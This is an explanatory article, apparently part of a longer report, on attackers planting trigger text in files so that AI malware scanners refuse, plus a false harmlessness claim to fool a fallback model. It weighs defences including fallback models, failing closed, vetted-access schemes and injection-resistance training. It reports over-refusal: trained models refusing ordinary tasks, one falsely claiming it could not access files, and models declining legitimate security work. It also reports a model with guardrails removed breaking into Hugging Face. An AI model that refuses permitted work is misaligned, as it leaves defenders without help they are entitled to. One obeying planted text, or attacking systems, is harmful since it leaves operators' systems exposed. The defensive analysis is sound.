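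Nobody seems to have published a test of stripping comments from a file before sending it to the model, and attackers could get around it. Check Point's prototype kept its planted text in a string inside the program, where deleting it might change how the program runs. A script can also read its own source file, so malware could store part of its payload in a comment. It would be safer to send the complete file first and the stripped copy only after a refusal. If the model then analyses the stripped copy, the operator also learns that something in the comments probably caused the refusal.

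For agents, pruning the history helps only after a trigger has stopped the run. A harness could keep the trigger out of the history by having a separate model call read each page and pass on only the facts the agent needs. A refusal would then end only that call. This requires an extra call for every page, and the trigger could still reach the agent if the summary repeats it.

### The price of training agents to resist injection

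Labels should work better on a model trained to respect them with methods such as StruQ or SecAlign. In *The Autonomy Tax*, posted in March 2026, Li and Zhao measured how much such training impairs an agent. They gave small models 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. Each agent had up to ten steps per task.

The researchers added phrases typical of attacks to a random 30% of the tool results. Those phrases can't explain a failure at the first step, because an agent takes that step before it sees any tool result. The table gives percentages of the 97 tasks.

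| Model | Training | Valid first action | Refusal at first step | Malformed first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 | 14.4 |
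| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Training with StruQ or SecAlign cut the share of valid first actions from about 97% to between 23% and 54%. The StruQ models mostly wrote actions that the harness couldn't read, while the SecAlign models wrote refusals. When the researchers asked a SecAlign model to find a quarterly report in a folder, it replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for listing them.

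Every unfinished task ran to the ten-step limit because the harness treated each refusal or malformed action as a temporary error and tried again. Li and Zhao argue that the retries fail because the fault lies in the model, not the particular request. Their figures for Llama 3 with StruQ don't fit this well. It produced a valid first action on fewer than a quarter of the tasks but completed 80.4% of all tasks, so it must have recovered from about three-quarters of its invalid first actions. Mistral with SecAlign produced a valid first action more than twice as often but completed only one task. Valid first actions did fall, but that fall is a poor predictor of how many tasks an agent will finish.

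The researchers also report that training made the models worse at catching attacks. The untrained Llama 3 refused 83% of 289 attack prompts, while the versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign refused 37% and 27%. They counted an attack as caught only if the model refused, so a model that ignored a planted instruction and continued its work would count as having missed the attack, even though an operator worried about trigger text would want the model to do this.

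Meta SecAlign came within about two points of Llama 3 without the defensive training on first actions, and within one on completed tasks. How much such training hurts performance therefore seems to depend on how developers do it. All of these models were very small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters. Li and Zhao expect larger models to have the same fault but tested none. An operator can easily check a defended model for this fault by giving it some ordinary tasks with nothing planted in them.

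### Asking another model

ESET thinks no single model should have the authority to declare code safe, and that companies should compare the results of several models and other kinds of checks. Cohen's test supports this, because other models analysed the file that Claude's guardrail blocked.

Security companies have begun to build products this way. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors formed in July. The alliance has proposed a design that lets a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems for attacks, switch models when one refuses a task. The article also reports that Hugging Face had 17,600 intrusion logs to examine after the July break-in, and that Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyse the attackers' commands and code before the company's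 engineers switched to GLM-5.2.

A second model from a different company is probably the better choice, since models from the same company are likely to have guardrails that react to the same things. Even then, several models can refuse the same request. ExtraHop, a network threat detection company, asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a flaw in Windows' DNS software. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of active exploitation. Most completed the work when ExtraHop instead described a DNS server making connections it had no reason to make, but one major model refused every version. A scanner's operator can reword the instruction in this way, but can't reword the file being scanned.

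Attackers can also prepare for a fallback model. A file could contain trigger text to make the first model refuse and a false claim that the file is harmless to persuade the second. Attackers in the Hades campaign may have used both kinds of text. If the fallback model finds nothing wrong, the first model's refusal is still unexplained, so a scanner shouldn't release the file on the second verdict alone.

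### What failing closed costs

Cohen calls a refusal a "null result" and recommends sending the file to static analysis (examining code without running it), a sandbox or a person. ESET likewise says that missing output should trigger further checks. Neither gives figures for the extra work, but a made-up example shows its scale. If a company scans 10,000 files a day and the model refuses 0.5% of them, failing closed sends

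10,000 × 0.005 = 50 files

to review. At ten minutes each, they take a little over eight hours, or one analyst's working day.

An attacker can easily inflate that number. If they upload 500 harmless packages, each with one file that contains trigger text, the queue grows to 550 files and about 92 hours of work, enough for more than 11 analysts. If the company still has one analyst, who picks 50 files at random, the chance of examining any particular malicious file that day is 50 in 550, or about 9%.

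The malicious file does no harm while it waits in the queue. But programmers are also waiting for packages they need, and a manager may be tempted to release anything that has been held for more than a day. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers steer agents towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay.

Automatic checks can handle much of the extra work. If a second model and a sandbox together settled 80% of refused files, people would have 10 to review on a normal day and 110 during the attack. Grouping files that share the same planted passage would reduce the work further, but the attacker could get around this by having a language model write 500 different passages. The scanner could also limit how many unreviewed files it accepts from a new publisher, which would force the attacker to create more accounts.

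Detection that doesn't use a model keeps working when a model refuses. Besides the needless installation hook, the signs that exposed JFrog's sample included an unexplained dependency on Bun and a top-level file that decoded and ran a large disguised string. But simple rules are poor at identifying what unfamiliar disguised code does, which Cohen says is why companies added language models.

### Planted text and refusals as clues

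Cohen recommends treating text written to manipulate an analyser as a reason for suspicion, whatever the result of the analysis. A scanner could search each file for passages addressed to AI systems, or for paragraphs about weapons in ordinary code, before any model reads it.

A file that contains such text should be reviewed sooner, but the text alone should not decide the verdict. An automatic ban would block harmless projects such as the DokuWiki plugins with notices for agents. It could also block software that tests refusals, which may contain a test string, and the copies that security researchers keep of the text they study. An attacker could even get a rival's package banned by contributing a comment that contains the text.

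CrowdStrike, another security company, looks for information in the guardrail's reaction, an approach it calls "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published on 28 October 2026. Vendors build guardrails to keep models from helping attackers, so a guardrail's reaction can point to a problem that defenders can interpret and act on. For instance, if a model answers questions about every function in a program except one, a programmer might check that function first.

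A scanner could similarly treat a refusal as a clue that a file is malicious. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of the 10,000 daily files are malicious and that the 50 refused files include 3 of them. A file picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, while a refused file has a 6% chance. An attacker can weaken this clue by adding harmless files with trigger text. If 500 such files are also refused, the queue grows to 550 files and the chance that a refused file is malicious falls to 3 in 550, or about 0.5%.

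The wording of a request can also produce misleading clues, as ExtraHop's experience suggests. Refusals by the model itself may be even less consistent. When Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview without the extra safeguards on generally available models, the model still declined some legitimate security research. In one case it refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then later agreed to do the same research on the same code. A defender would need to repeat and reword a question before concluding much from a refusal. An attacker searching someone else's code could do the same.

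### Whether the guardrail or the pipeline is at fault

David Bianco of Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden that refusals place on security teams. He accepts that guardrails make sense for the general public but regards them as a bug in a security operations center (SOC). Every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. Attackers can avoid refusals by running open-weight models with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or by removing the safety training from another model. John Scott-Railton, who investigates spyware at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, has also argued that strict refusals give attackers an advantage.

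Bianco wants security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to have either a fallback or a model that doesn't refuse. He isn't asking vendors to remove guardrails for everyone. In a newsletter for Cisco Talos, he adds that an agent's limits belong in the security team's own harness, where the team can adjust them to its risks and lift one temporarily with proper authorisation.

ESET and Cohen direct their advice at the people who build the pipelines, the series of checks a file passes through. They attribute the damage to trusting a single model or treating a file as safe when the model gives no answer. Cohen shares some of Bianco's concern, warning that making a model more cautious can give attackers a more reliable way to disable it.

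The harm a refusal causes depends on the job. Holding back a new package for a few hours does little harm, and a scanner's operator can fix the error handling today without waiting for a vendor. Looser guardrails wouldn't make a scanner with poor error handling safe, because it could also treat a timeout or a truncated answer as a clean result. ESET and Cohen therefore have the better argument for package scanning.

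Bianco's argument is stronger for incident response. Hugging Face needed its logs analysed, which careful error handling would not have done. He acknowledges that harnesses should flag refusals for a person, but points out that this takes time the attacker can use.

His claim about open-weight models partly weakens the case for loosening restrictions on commercial ones. If open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, as he says, defenders can use them too. But many teams lack the staff or hardware to run them. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business.

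### Access for vetted security teams

Vendors have responded by relaxing their cybersecurity safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI started a pilot in February 2026 and now runs a two-level scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the first level, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, including those who analyse malware or respond to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work.

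Anthropic's equivalent scheme has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and incident response and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic warned in October that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by users outside the scheme. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. The scheme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but Fable is not listed.

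Vetted access offers only limited protection against trigger text. Anthropic changes only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved customers, and its safeguards in other areas, such as biology, apply at every level. A comment about biological weapons like the one in Hades could therefore still stop a vetted analyst's work. In a test like Cohen's, Defense Access might prevent a block caused by the worm itself but not one caused by the text above it. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still get some refusals in permitted security work.

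An OpenAI help page appears to say that Daybreak Blue customers still face the standard safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and that only Daybreak Red customers get fewer refusals. If so, most defenders would have to choose between the newest models and one that refuses less often.

Companies that sell scanners need approval that covers their products as well as their own staff. Anthropic requires a separate application for each product and accepts only defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI lets companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their security products.

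Removing the guardrail also leaves in place the refusals a model learned in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Blue removes the guardrail from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests, such as testing attacks on systems in live use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, on a set of advanced requests, standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, the Daybreak Blue version to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive, to 95%. Training therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals in that test. The requests were about developing attacks, and the guardrail may matter more when someone asks what a piece of malware does.

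### What looser models would release

The types of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber answers 95% of the time include how to bypass logins and how to combine several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares levels of access to an earlier generation of models. When asked to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework, GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards blocked the request or offered safer help, while the version for vetted users wrote the exploit. That version declined a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live site, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and broke into a test server.

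Defenders have good reason to want this, because running an exploit directly tests whether a repair works, but someone with a stolen account would get the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can serve either purpose, so the vendor has to judge the customer more than the request. That explains the conditions on logins and keys, and Anthropic's rule that most participants let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

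For everyone else, safeguards are getting stricter. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may therefore refuse legitimate work. The break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by a model whose guardrails OpenAI had removed to test its capabilities, gives vendors a reason for caution.

A malware scanner needs far less freedom than a team that tests exploits, because it only has to report what a file does and whether to block it. A vendor could let the model read files on any subject but restrict its answer to a verdict with short reasons, so that the guardrail would only need to check the output. A passage about nuclear weapons in a login script would then be unlikely to trigger it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer this, and their vetted-access schemes, which deal with cybersecurity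 requests, are not a substitute.
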